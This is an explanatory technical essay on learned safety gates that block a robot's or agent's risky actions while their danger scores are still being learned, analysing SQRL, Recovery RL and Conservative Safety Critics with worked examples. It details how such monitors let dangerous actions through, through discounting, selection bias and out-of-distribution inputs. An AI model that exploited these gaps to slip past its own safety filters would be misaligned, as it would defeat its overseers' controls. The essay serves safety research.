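# Gating AI actions on learned risk estimates that have not yet converged

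## What a learned gate is, and what it needs from its risk estimate

A learned gate is a rule that determines, before an artificial agent acts, whether a proposed action may run. It uses a danger score, a learned estimate of how likely the action is to lead to failure, now or later. The gate blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold and lets it run otherwise. Engineers put such gates on robots, where they are usually called safety filters, and more recently on software agents that carry out commands for a user. Most proofs that a gate keeps its agent safe assume that the danger score is already accurate. In practice, the agent often gathers the data for the score by acting, so the gate has to work while the score is still changing, and it has to keep working after conditions change. These proofs do not cover those periods, when most accidents may well happen.

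### A robot near a staircase

Suppose a wheeled robot cleans the top floor of an office building, where one corridor ends at a staircase. In this example, the robot's state consists of its position, its speed and the wetness of the floor, and the robot fails if it falls down the stairs. An action is a command to the wheels. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. After every action, the robot's software records the old state, the action, the new state and whether the robot has failed. These records are stored in the replay buffer, from which the training procedure later draws its examples.

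When the policy proposes action a in state s, the gate computes the score Q(s, a) and lets the action run if the score is at most a threshold ε of, say, 5%. A miss is a dangerous action that the gate accepts, and a false alarm is a safe action that it refuses. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Some designers instead add a margin to the score, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. *FAITH* (2026), a method for machines with many controls to set at once, accepts an action if the score plus a margin is at most zero, on a scale where negative numbers mean safety. The margin compensates only for errors smaller than itself, so the learned filter has its intended property only up to learning errors.

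A gate also needs a fallback, meaning whatever the system does when the gate refuses an action or when no action passes. The cleaning robot can brake, but a drone in flight has no such obvious harmless option. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists finding something safe to do while a human checks a risky proposal as one of the difficulties of human oversight. In *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020), the agent samples several actions from the policy, discards those with scores above the threshold and, if none remain, takes the action with the lowest score. Model predictive shielding, reviewed in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026), switches to a separate backup policy whenever it cannot certify that the robot could recover from the learned action. The choice of fallback matters before the risk estimate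 has converged, because a fallback that picks the lowest score relies on the same estimates as the gate, and one error can corrupt both. A backup policy avoids that problem, but only if somebody has built a controller that is actually safe.

A gate can cause the wrong action to be recorded in the replay buffer. Suppose the policy proposes driving at the stairs, the gate blocks this, and the robot brakes safely. If the software records the action as "drive at the stairs", the critic will learn that driving at the stairs is harmless. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore has the critic learn from the executed action, not the proposed one. Even with correct records, the policy loses information, because a hard switch to a fixed fallback makes the executed action independent of the policy (*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, 2026). Different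 unsafe proposals then lead to the same braking manoeuvre, so the outcome doesn't show which proposal was worse.

### How a score learns about delayed danger

A safety critic is a neural network that gives a danger score for a state and an action, and that learns from experience of failures. It is not enough for the critic to recognise a failure, because once the robot is over the edge no action helps. The critic has to give a high score to the earlier move that made the fall unavoidable, and the record of that move contains no failure at all. Srinivasan and colleagues handle this with the Bellman update, the standard device of reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error). It builds the score of an action from the score of whatever comes next:

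Q(s, a) ← I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy takes there, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1. So any action in a failed state scores 1, and any other action scores slightly less than the average score of the next action.

Suppose the robot's first move on a wet floor starts a slide that nothing can stop, and the robot goes over the edge on its fifth move. All scores start at zero, γ is 0.99, and the training procedure passes repeatedly over the replay buffer, each time using the scores from the previous pass. The first pass gives the fallen state a score of 1 and changes nothing else. The second pass raises the fifth move's score to 0.99, the third raises the fourth move's to 0.98, and so on until the sixth raises the first move's to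 0.95. For the first five passes, the gate would have accepted the first move with a score of zero, although the replay buffer already held the complete record of the fall.

The discount factor makes the risk estimate understate distant failures, however long it is trained. With γ at 0.9, a fall certain to happen 30 moves later scores 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a gate with a 5% threshold allows the action. A discounted score is close to the probability of failure only for failures that come soon, and whoever sets the threshold has to allow for that.

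Errors in a risk estimate spread backwards from later states to earlier ones, as the risk itself does. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (Song, Park and Lee, 2026) studies this in critics that predict reward, where the recursion has the same form. If every update adds a random error with variance σ², the paper's bound on the long-run squared error is σ²/(1 − γ²), under the simplifying assumption of a linear update. For γ = 0.99 that is about 50σ², so an error of one percentage point per update can grow to about seven points, which is larger than a 5% threshold. In a small gridworld with noise added to the training targets, the ordinary one-step critic had its large errors in the states farthest from the goal. Errors like these are especially harmful to a gate, because refusing an action can still do some good when a failure is many moves away.

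*DisCor* (2020) shows that new experience does not necessarily correct such errors in critics of this kind, even when the agent tries a move whose danger it had underrated. The training target for a move comes from the learned score of the next state, so if that score is wrong, even an accurate new record yields a wrong target.

### Three conditions under one name

A danger score has converged if its error is small on all the states and actions that the gated system will encounter. A score may not have converged because the robot has made too few observations, because training has not settled, or because the data come from a different policy or environment. These causes require different fixes.

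The most obvious problem is a shortage of observations. The critic learns what is dangerous from failures, and failures are rare in any usable system. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) note that if the environment gives only a yes-or-no signal of failure, an agent that learns only from its own trials must fail at least a few times. More training on the same replay buffer cannot make up for failures that are not in it.

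Unsettled training, by contrast, is a problem of computation. In the slide example, the buffer held all the necessary data, but the scores had not caught up. More passes help, but it is hard to know when to stop. The natural gauge is the Bellman error, the gap between the two sides of the update rule. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, found it a poor one, so a flat training curve is weak evidence that a gate is ready. Their bounds imply that, with γ = 0.99, an average gap of 0.001 is compatible with an average score error anywhere from 0.0005 to 0.1, which is twice a 5% threshold. The Bellman error is even less reliable when data are missing. Suppose the buffer contains the robot's move from the corridor to the landing but nothing about what happens afterwards. Scores of zero for that move and the next one satisfy the update rule exactly, even if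 every continuation from the landing ends in a fall. In standard benchmarks, too, methods that minimised the Bellman error directly achieved a smaller gap but a larger true error than iterative methods did.

A critic that has plenty of records and has finished training can still be wrong if those records come from the wrong source. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic whose buffer contains only the actions of a cautious safety policy, which may never grasp the bag that the robot has to move. The critic then has almost no data on the task actions it has to judge, such as dragging the bag along the table. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that records from a random early policy make a critic too pessimistic, because even a careful move looks dangerous if reckless ones always followed it. This happens because a′ in the update rule depends on the policy.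 When the policy improves, the true danger of an unchanged action changes too, so a score that was accurate becomes inaccurate even though nothing in the building has changed.

The building may also change after training. A difference between the situations in training and those in use is called distribution shift, and Amodei and colleagues observed in 2016 that when it occurs, safety checks that depend on learned systems may "fail silently and unpredictably". More training passes or more data of the old kind will not fix this.

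### How many clean trials a threshold needs

In the simplest case, we can calculate how much data is enough. Suppose the robot performs an action n times, independently and under the same conditions, and never fails. If the true probability of failure on each attempt is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability is 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this formula for small medical trials and warn against calling a treatment safe because a few patients were unharmed.

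Under this formula, robots need many clean trials to support a low threshold. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, calculates that 20 clean trials leave an upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, and 50 leave 5.8%. Supporting a threshold of 5% takes 59 clean trials, and supporting 1% takes 299, or 473 trials if one of them fails. Lower confidence requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which deals with the certification of learned policies, arrives at about 45 clean episodes for a threshold of 5% at 90% confidence.

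These counts are also minimums. *Physical AI* notes that robot trials may be correlated through a shared setup or operator, in which case 299 trials carry less information than 299 independent ones, and that such bounds do not establish robustness to distribution shift. The bounds also apply only to the average failure rate. If the robot meets 50 kinds of situation equally often and is safe in 49 of them, a failure rate of 50% in the remaining one still gives an average of 1%. Supporting the 1% level separately for each kind would take 50 × 299 trials, nearly 15,000. A critic avoids the need for so many trials by generalising from one situation to similar ones, which is the reason for using a neural network, but the formula does not guarantee that it generalises correctly. And if the policy is still learning, the bound applies only to the version that was tested.

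### Choosing among noisy scores

A gate can fail almost every time even when its risk score is correct on average. Suppose the policy offers 20 candidate actions, each with a true danger of 10%, and the threshold is 5%. The robot has tried each action 10 times, and the score is the share of those trials that ended in failure. One failure in ten trials already gives a score of 10%, so a candidate passes only if none of its trials failed, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The probability that none of the 20 candidates passes is 0.65²⁰, or about 0.0002. At least one therefore passes almost every time (on average seven do), and the gate runs an action that has a score of zero but is twice as dangerous as the threshold allows.

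Each of the 20 scores is unbiased, but looking only at those that pass introduces a bias, known in statistics as the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures this bias in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best on a small test. If a candidate is truly worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the noise, its measured score is right on average, but in the cases where the loop accepts it, the score is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations. When a loop reused the same 16 test items throughout, its final score exceeded its accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The robot's gate selects for low scores rather than high ones, so the same bias makes danger look smaller than it is.

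Running more trials helps only slowly. With 100 trials per candidate instead of 10, each candidate has about a 6% chance of passing, and there is still a 69% chance that at least one of the 20 passes. A stricter rule that requires 59 clean trials, the number that supports a 5% threshold, lowers the chance that any of the 20 passes to about 4%. That figure applies to candidates with a true risk of 10%. If all 20 had a true risk just above 5%, at least one would pass 63% of the time, and lowering that chance to 5% would require 117 clean trials of every candidate.

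The example assumes that the 20 errors are independent, but errors in a single neural network's scores are not. If the candidates were near copies of one another and shared one error, they would all pass 35% of the time and all fail otherwise. That is lower than the near certainty in the example, but still high. A policy that learns alongside the gate may recreate the problem, because it searches for actions that have a high expected reward and also pass, and some of those pass because the critic underestimates their risk.

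### Refused actions leave no evidence

When the gate raises a false alarm, unlike with a miss, it also blocks the evidence of its mistake, because nobody finds out whether an action would have been safe if the robot never performs it. This missing evidence is called censored feedback, and the standard example is bank lending. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, so a model that wrongly rejects a class of good applicants never gets the repayment records that would correct it. *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* (2020) lists spam detection and motion planning for self-driving cars among the other cases.

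*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) explains that an underestimate of risk therefore tends to be corrected after a failure, while an overestimate may last forever. Suppose one of the cleaning robot's actions has a true danger of 2%, which a threshold of 5% ought to allow. The robot tries it three times before the engineers switch the gate on, and there is a chance of about 6% that at least one trial fails. If exactly one does, the score stands at 33%. Bringing it down to 5% would take 17 further clean trials, and the gate permits none of them. Now suppose an action with a true danger of 30% survives its first three trials. The gate accepts it, the robot keeps using it, and the first failure will almost certainly push the score over the threshold.

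Yang, Payani and Naghizadeh (2024) formalize this in *Generalization Error Bounds for Learning under Censored Feedback*. They bound the probability that the learner's estimate of the whole population is wrong by more than a given amount, using a sum of two terms. The term for the accepted region shrinks exponentially as data arrive. The term for the refused region stays constant however long the system runs, because it depends on the number of examples from that region in the initial data set, which never grows. They propose exploration, which means accepting some cases that the rule would refuse. In their numerical example, the learner had to accept about 10% of the cases in a band beyond the threshold before the bound improved at all, and accepting about 20% gave a bound nearly as tight as accepting every case in the band.

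For a lender that is a business expense, but a gate would have to run one in ten of the actions in that band despite risk scores too high to pass, and some of those actions will be as risky as their scores indicate. Pacchiano and colleagues try to explore more selectively. Before each decision they retrain the model as if the new applicant had already repaid, and they accept if the retrained model predicts repayment. Among the cases that the current model rejects, this procedure was three to five times more likely to accept a good one than a bad one. But *Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (2023) points out that this kind of optimism raises the rate of false acceptances, which for a gate are misses.

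An overcautious gate may still recover. Because a neural network generalises, evidence about accepted actions may lower the risk scores of similar refused ones. A fallback that runs the lowest-scoring action will also sometimes run an action above the threshold and record the result. Whether either mechanism is strong enough depends on the case.

### From safe exploration to learned gates

The problem of safe exploration is older than its name, but an influential description came from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, who listed it among five research problems about accidents in machine learning. An agent has to try actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and some of those actions are disastrous. In their example, a cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but should not put a wet mop into an electrical outlet. They granted that engineers can often write the necessary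 rules by hand, such as one that overrides a robot helicopter's policy near the ground. Such rules work if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but Amodei and colleagues doubted that this would be true for an agent that runs a power grid.

Learned danger scores avoid the need for a list of prohibitions. In 2008, Hans and colleagues learned a "safety function" and a backup policy for industrial control, work that Srinivasan and colleagues cite as a precursor. Two papers from 2020 gave the safety critic the form described here. Bharadhwaj and colleagues objected that many earlier methods needed a safe controller or a list of unsafe states in advance, or became safe only after training had converged. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that their gate keeps the risk below the threshold if the critic already estimates the danger correctly. Other researchers worked on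 shields, which are gates derived from formal analysis of a model of the environment, and on conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from labelled examples.

There is little doubt that a correct gate can prevent safety violations. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), a filter with strict guarantees allowed none throughout training in two tasks, with five random seeds each. However, the theorem behind that result assumes a valid filter, which a critic that is still learning does not provide. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* similarly criticizes recent systems that screen a robot's actions with a learned critic for using the critic's confidence as a score rather than as a probability with a guaranteed error rate.

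## A danger score learned first in a practice environment

A safety critic learns from failures, so its designers have to decide where those failures should happen. In Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic in a practice environment, where failures do little harm, and then transfer it to the target task. The practice environment can be a simulation, a robot that moves slowly, or a room with a person ready to step in. The aim was to limit risk throughout learning on the target task, not just at the end.

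Learning the danger score first in a practice environment moves the failures there but does not prevent them. Luo and Ma (2021) report in *Learning Barrier Certificates* that methods of this kind needed at least 80 unsafe trajectories even on a simple inverted pendulum.

### Practice, then the real task

In the first phase, called pre-training, the agent learns an easier version of the task while the critic learns from the agent's failures through the Bellman update. The critic needs examples of many kinds of failure, so the agent uses soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards a policy for varying its actions as well as for doing the task. The gate is already on in this phase, and the program samples actions from the policy until it finds risky ones that still pass, with scores just below the threshold. The outcomes of these actions show most clearly where the boundary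 between safe and unsafe actions lies.

Practice lasts 500,000 steps by default, the same as training on the new task, and a million steps for the hardest task. The engineers choose the threshold and the discount factor during practice, because trying different values on the real task would be unsafe.

In the second phase, fine-tuning, the agent starts the new task with the policy and the critic from practice. The gate discards ("masks") candidate actions whose danger scores are too high, and the program picks one of the rest, favouring those the policy makes more likely. If no action passes, the program runs the one with the lowest score. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but limited the reward it could collect in the rest of the episode (one attempt at the task). Training also penalises the policy for proposing actions with high scores, so the gate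 should discard fewer actions over time.

### What the safety theorem assumes

According to the theorem, every policy the agent goes through while learning the new task has a discounted probability of failure below the threshold. The proof requires four assumptions. First, after pre-training, the critic gives the true danger of every state and action the agent has experienced. Second, any action that can lead straight to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold. Third, the practice data cover every state and action the agent encounters in the new task. Fourth, every non-failure state has an action that can lead to another non-failure state. Srinivasan and colleagues state that they make these assumptions for the analysis but not in their experiments.

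The theorem follows almost directly from its assumption that the critic is already accurate. The score is defined as the discounted probability of failure, and the gate removes every action whose score is too high, so if the scores are right, the remaining actions must be below the threshold. The theorem does not establish that pre-training produces correct scores, or how large an error the gate can tolerate. If an action's true score is 0.14 but the critic's estimate is too low by 0.05, the action passes a threshold of 0.1. Such underestimates will also be more common among the actions that pass than among all candidates, because the gate selects for low scores.

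Even a perfect critic could be wrong about the new task, because the paper defines the true danger using the physics of the practice environment. If the floor of the new building is more slippery, the same action in the same state is more dangerous than it was in practice, and none of the four assumptions rules this out.

The coverage assumption is least plausible where the new task differs most from the old one. A legged robot that has practised walking at 0.3 metres per second has rarely been in the positions it passes through at 0.4. Its state consists of continuous quantities such as joint angles and speeds, so states almost never recur exactly, and the critic has to generalise from similar ones. Censored feedback makes the problem worse, because the gate is already on during practice. Varied exploration and the preference for borderline actions partly counteract this. But SQRL cannot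 detect when the critic is scoring a state and action outside its data, so the gate treats that score like any other.

The assumption that there is always a way out is also doubtful. Luo and Ma drop it and allow for irrecoverable states, which lead to failure whatever the agent does but are not failures themselves. The cleaning robot is in such a state once it starts sliding towards the stairs.

### Why the guarantee covers only discounted danger

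Because of discounting, the theorem guarantees little about distant failures, even with a perfect critic. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a failure that is certain to occur 50 steps later scores about 0.005. A gate with a threshold of 0.05 blocks an action that makes failure certain only if the failure is at most 28 steps away.

SQRL's default settings give the danger score an even shorter horizon. With a discount factor of 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, an action that is certain to lead to a fall seven steps later scores about 0.08 and is allowed. If the fall is six steps away, the action scores about 0.12 and is blocked. For comparison, the four-legged robot's episodes in the experiments last 500 steps.

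How much the gate's short range matters depends on how late the agent can still prevent a failure. The gate checks every action, so a fall that is 50 steps away now will come within range later. If the robot can still steady itself six steps before the fall, the short range does no harm and avoids some false alarms. If the decisive mistake happens earlier, the gate allows it and blocks only later actions, which is too late to prevent the fall.

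Small risks can also add up even when every action's score stays below the threshold. Suppose every available action carries a 4% chance of immediate failure. With the default settings, each action scores about 0.085, so the gate accepts all of them, and the agent has an 87% chance of failing within 50 steps. The discounted probability of failure still stays below 0.1 throughout, which is the bound the theorem guarantees. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that an action's chance of immediate failure is either zero or above 10%, but real motors and floors are unlikely to meet that assumption.

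A discount factor of 1 would solve both problems. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, note that the score is then the probability of ever failing, provided that episodes end at the first failure. But training becomes less stable. The bound from Song and colleagues on the long-run squared error is about 26 times as large for a discount factor of 0.99 as for 0.7. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, describe the same conflict for a related score, which predicts the worst safety reading the robot will ever reach. A single number again determines both how stable training is and how accurate the result can be.

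Their solution is to use several recorded steps at once. The training target is the worst safety reading over a random number of future steps, and it only sometimes includes the critic's own estimate of what comes after. This reduces dependence on that estimate early in training, when it is usually inaccurate. On simulated and real humanoid robots, the method located the boundary of the safe states more accurately than one-step updates did.

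In *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) keep the discount but make the penalty for a failure larger the later it occurs in the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty is 10 at the start and about 1,940 at step 50, which cancels the discounting. Their guarantee, too, holds only for an optimal critic. They trained the filter in a simulator whose typical error was about 15 degrees, then tested it on a soft robotic limb that had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. In theory an action can pass if its safety value is above 0, but on the real limb they had to raise the threshold to 90. The limb stayed within its limits, but the filter was very conservative.

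### What the experiments measured

Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL in three simulated environments. In a navigation task, the agent could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer way around them, and random noise disturbed its movements. Every method they compared learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was also safe while learning, with a fall rate of about 1%. In the second, a four-legged Minitaur robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time during learning. An agent that went through the same two phases without a critic fell roughly three times as often.

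The third task was to turn a cube in a robotic hand with 24 degrees of freedom. The hand practised quarter turns and then had to turn the cube an eighth of a turn further. It dropped the cube least often with SQRL, but the agent without a critic did better at the task itself. The paper attributes this to the gate, which could be overly cautious.

These results show that a critic trained in practice can reduce failures even if nobody has shown that it is accurate, but they do not test the theorem. Minitaur's 5% failure rate is below the default threshold of 10%, but the threshold limits a discounted risk that barely extends past the next few steps, while the 5% includes falls at any point in the episode. The new tasks were also fairly close to the old ones, so they tested the coverage assumption only mildly. One variant raised the friction of Minitaur's feet by 25%, which also changes the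 physics, and the method reportedly still worked.

In the navigation task, the agent took the long way around the pits when the threshold was 0.05 and went between them when it was 0.2, so a user can trade safety against speed. The threshold also determines how far ahead the gate can detect danger. With the discount factor listed for this task, 0.65, the gate blocks actions that are certain to lead to a fall within six steps at a threshold of 0.05, but only within three steps at 0.2.

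*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024) reports a similar result from an independent comparison. SQRL had fewer violations than the other existing methods in most cases, but more than the paper's own method, which uses an ensemble of learned models.

Thananjeyan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on SQRL, compared it with their own method, Recovery RL, giving both the same pre-trained critic. SQRL uses the critic to reject actions and to penalise the policy. Recovery RL leaves the policy to pursue its task and, when the gate refuses an action, hands control to a separate recovery policy trained to reduce the danger. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method, so what happens after a refusal matters a good deal. When the task was to pull out a block without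 toppling its neighbours, a recovery policy that only followed the critic's scores did much worse than one that also planned with a learned model of the environment. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors. If so, SQRL's fallback is a weak point, because it relies on the scores alone.

They also found that in most tasks the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. In those cases the gate had detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy could not deal with it.

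### A critic that starts out too pessimistic

In the earlier example of the sliding robot, all scores started at zero, so the gate at first accepted everything. Srinivasan and colleagues had the opposite problem. At the beginning of training, their critic predicted that most actions would end in failure, so the gate rejected most of the safe actions that would have led to more reward. This probably happened because the early policy was reckless, and its records made even careful moves look dangerous. A gate that has not converged can therefore be far too strict or far too lax, depending on the network's starting values and the policy that supplied the first data.

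They responded by drawing the next action a′ in the Bellman update from the policy without the gate, while the agent still collected its data with the gate on. In theory, a′ should come from the gated policy, because the score is supposed to measure that policy's danger. But with this change, the critic's early false alarms no longer determine which next actions enter its training targets. They also trained the critic on a small buffer of recent trajectories, so that the early records soon dropped out.

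With this change, the score estimates the danger of taking an action and then continuing without a gate, which is normally higher than the danger of continuing with one. The score will therefore remain somewhat pessimistic even after training has settled. The theorem is about the danger of the gated policy, so it no longer applies directly to this critic.

An appendix compares Minitaur with and without online training, in which the critic keeps learning while the agent acts. During pre-training, the robot with online training fell less often on average, and its failure rate was more stable. On the faster task, the authors report a significantly higher reward with online training and attribute it to a less pessimistic critic. So online training seems to correct at least some false alarms even with the gate on.

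Continued learning cannot replace practice, however. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed the pre-training of the critic and the recovery policy in the block task, performance dropped much more than when they removed the online updates. They normally supplied 20,000 recorded steps of practice, but 1,000 were enough for good performance, which deteriorated significantly only below that number. The researchers deliberately collected records with many failures. For the block task, they guided the arm towards the target block and added random noise to its movements once it was close enough to topple something.

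### Questions outside the training data

Srinivasan and colleagues left the handling of unfamiliar states and actions to future work. A later approach is to collect data on the actions that the critic will have to score. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* fills half of the replay buffer with trajectories from the task policy and half with trajectories from the cautious safety policy. In a test with a real robot arm and an open bag of sweets, a filter trained without this mixture allowed erratic movements and spilled sweets in 20% of trials. However, the method assumes that the task policy is fixed and available in advance. A policy that is still learning will later propose actions that are in neither half.

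*FAITH* deals with a policy that changes during training. On some trajectories it lets the backup policy act, so that the critic's data include the cautious actions its training target relies on. Without these trajectories, the share of safe runs fell from 100% to 98% in a simulated driving task and to 84% in a simple braking task. The 84% is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 28 points, so the drop probably came mostly from one or two of them, and a designer who trained the system only once might have missed it.

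The other approach is to treat unfamiliarity as a danger. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) trains several networks to predict what will happen next and counts strong disagreement between them as a failure. The filter steers away from situations that the networks cannot predict. In one test, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. The arm failed in 41% of attempts without a filter, in 30% with an older filter that ignored the uncertainty, and in 20% with the new filter. But the new filter changed 38% of the arm's actions, compared with 7% for the older one, and left 8% of attempts unfinished instead of 1%.

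Seo and colleagues use held-out examples to set the level of disagreement between networks that counts as a failure. This step comes with a statistical guarantee that limits how often the filter mistakes a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one. The guarantee does not limit how often the filter mistakes an unfamiliar situation for a familiar one, which is the more dangerous error for a gate and can happen when the networks agree on a wrong prediction.

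If a filter keeps an agent away from everything unfamiliar, the agent might never collect the data needed to make the filter less restrictive. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, address this by retraining the filter as the agent collects data. They train the filter inside a learned model of the environment, where failures do no harm, and penalise it for entering regions where the model is uncertain. They use the filter in the real environment only after it has passed an evaluation. The agent then explores within the region that the filter allows, the new data reduce the model's uncertainty over a larger region, and the next filter is less restrictive. In a cart-balancing task and a simulated walking task, this reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established methods. The filter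 can still allow failures if the model is wrong in regions where its estimated uncertainty is low.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) similarly uses the critic's uncertainty to control how strongly the filter intervenes. As the agent gets safer, failures become rare in the replay buffer, and the critic can forget them. To counter this, the method also stores unsafe records in a separate buffer and samples from it throughout training.

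## A danger score trained to overestimate risk

A critic scores every action, including unfamiliar ones. Its designers can compensate by training it to give conservative scores, which overestimate danger where data are sparse. Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, takes this approach. The agent learns its task and its danger score at the same time, using a yes-or-no signal of failure, without the practice environment that SQRL needs. CSC is designed to keep the probability of failure below a limit in every round of training, including the early ones.

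### Conservative Q-learning in reverse

The method adapts *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In offline learning, an agent learns from a fixed log of past experience and cannot try anything new. A reward critic trained on this log may greatly overestimate the value of an action missing from it, and the policy then learns to pick that action because the log has no data to correct the estimate. Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the training loss that lowers the values of actions the policy proposes and raises the values of actions in the log. The critic then underestimates the policy's expected value, which is the safer error for a reward.

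For danger, the safer error is a score that is too high, so Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign of the added term. Their critic minimises

α · (E_log[Q(s, a)] − E_policy[Q(s, a)]) + ½ · E_log[(Q(s, a) − target)²]

E_log is an average over the states and actions in the replay buffer. E_policy uses the same states but draws the actions from the current policy. The squared term pulls every score towards the target, which is the right-hand side of the Bellman update. The other term raises the danger scores of proposed actions and lowers those of logged ones, and α sets its weight. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the same reversal for costs in industrial control.

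Suppose the cleaning robot is near the landing and can either brake or drive on, with a target of 3% for both actions. In the log, the robot braked 80% of the time and drove on 20% of the time, but the current policy proposes driving on 60% of the time. If the critic stores a separate score for each action, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(a) = target + α · (p/q − 1)

where p is the action's share of the policy's proposals and q is its share of the log. With α at 0.05, driving on scores 3% + 0.05 · (3 − 1), or 13%, and braking scores 3% + 0.05 · (0.5 − 1), or 0.5%. A gate with a 5% threshold now stops the robot from driving on, although the recorded outcomes of the two actions were equally good.

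The score averages 8% over the policy's proposals, instead of 3%. The method's theory guarantees an overestimate only for this average. A single action can still score too low, as braking does here. If braking on a wet floor were the dangerous choice, the added term would make the gate more likely to allow it.

The overestimate disappears when the policy proposes actions in the same proportions as the log, because p/q is then 1 for every action. It grows for actions that the gate refuses, because the log contains only executed actions, whereas p comes from the policy without the gate. If refusals cut the share of driving on in the log to 5% while the policy still proposes it 60% of the time, its danger score rises to 58% with no new failures. Censored feedback usually leaves a false alarm uncorrected, but this loss can push the mistaken score even higher. The effect fades only when the policy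 stops proposing the action, which it eventually should, since its training penalises high danger scores.

### A threshold that starts at zero

CSC collects data in rounds called epochs and sets a new threshold for each:

ε = (1 − γ) · (χ − failure rate in the last epoch)

Here χ is the allowed probability of failure per episode. In the main experiments, χ was 0.03 and the discount factor γ was 0.99, so the threshold after an epoch without failures is 0.0003. If 1% of the episodes failed, the threshold is 0.0002, and if more than 3% failed, it is negative.

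These thresholds are far stricter than SQRL's. An action that is certain to be followed by a fall 500 steps later, at the end of the longest possible episode, still scores 0.7% after discounting and would be rejected. But a threshold of 0.03% is useful only if the critic can distinguish risks that small. By the formula for clean trials, supporting a risk estimate that low for a single action would take about 10,000 trials without a failure.

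The first epoch has no earlier failure rate, so the algorithm uses χ instead. This makes both the difference and the threshold zero. An action then passes only if its danger score is zero or less, and a reasonable probability estimate is almost never that low. If more than 3% of the first epoch's episodes end in failure, the second threshold is negative and the gate blocks even an action with a score of zero.

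The program draws 100 actions from the policy and, if none passes, runs the one with the lowest danger score. It relies on this fallback for almost every decision at the start of training, when the critic is least accurate. With an untrained critic, the choice among the 100 actions is arbitrary.

The threshold may not matter much later either. Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that, in practice, the program draws all 100 samples and takes the lowest-scoring action that passes, or the lowest-scoring of all if none passes. Either way, it takes the lowest-scoring of the 100. If the code follows this description, the gate just ranks the samples, and the threshold χ affects behaviour only through the policy's training.

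Ranking actions by their danger scores is vulnerable to the winner's curse, and adding the same margin to every score does not help because the lowest score stays the lowest. A margin helps only if it raises the scores of poorly known actions more than those of well-known ones, as the p/q term does.

### What the bound requires

The main theorem limits the probability of failure after each policy update. With high probability,

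P(failure) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · m/(1 − γ)²

The first term, χ, is the allowed rate. ζ is the sampling error in the estimate of the last epoch's failure rate, which comes from a limited number of episodes, and it shrinks with more episodes. The other two terms involve the advantage of an action, which is how much more dangerous the action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Δ is the critic's average overestimate of this advantage, so this pessimism lowers the bound. The last term allows for the change in the policy. The step limit δ caps how far an update can move the policy's action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and m is the size of the new policy's largest expected advantage in any state.

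The experiments use γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, which makes the last term 0.141 · 0.99 · m/0.0001, or about 1,400m. If an update changes the expected danger by at most one percentage point in any state, m is 0.01 and the bound, ignoring sampling error, is 0.03 − 100Δ + 14. When Δ is 0.13, the bound is 1.03, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. When Δ is 0.14, the bound equals the allowed rate of 0.03. When Δ is 0.15, the bound is negative, which is impossible for a probability, so the premises cannot all hold. The bound is therefore informative only if the overestimate falls within a range of about one percentage point.

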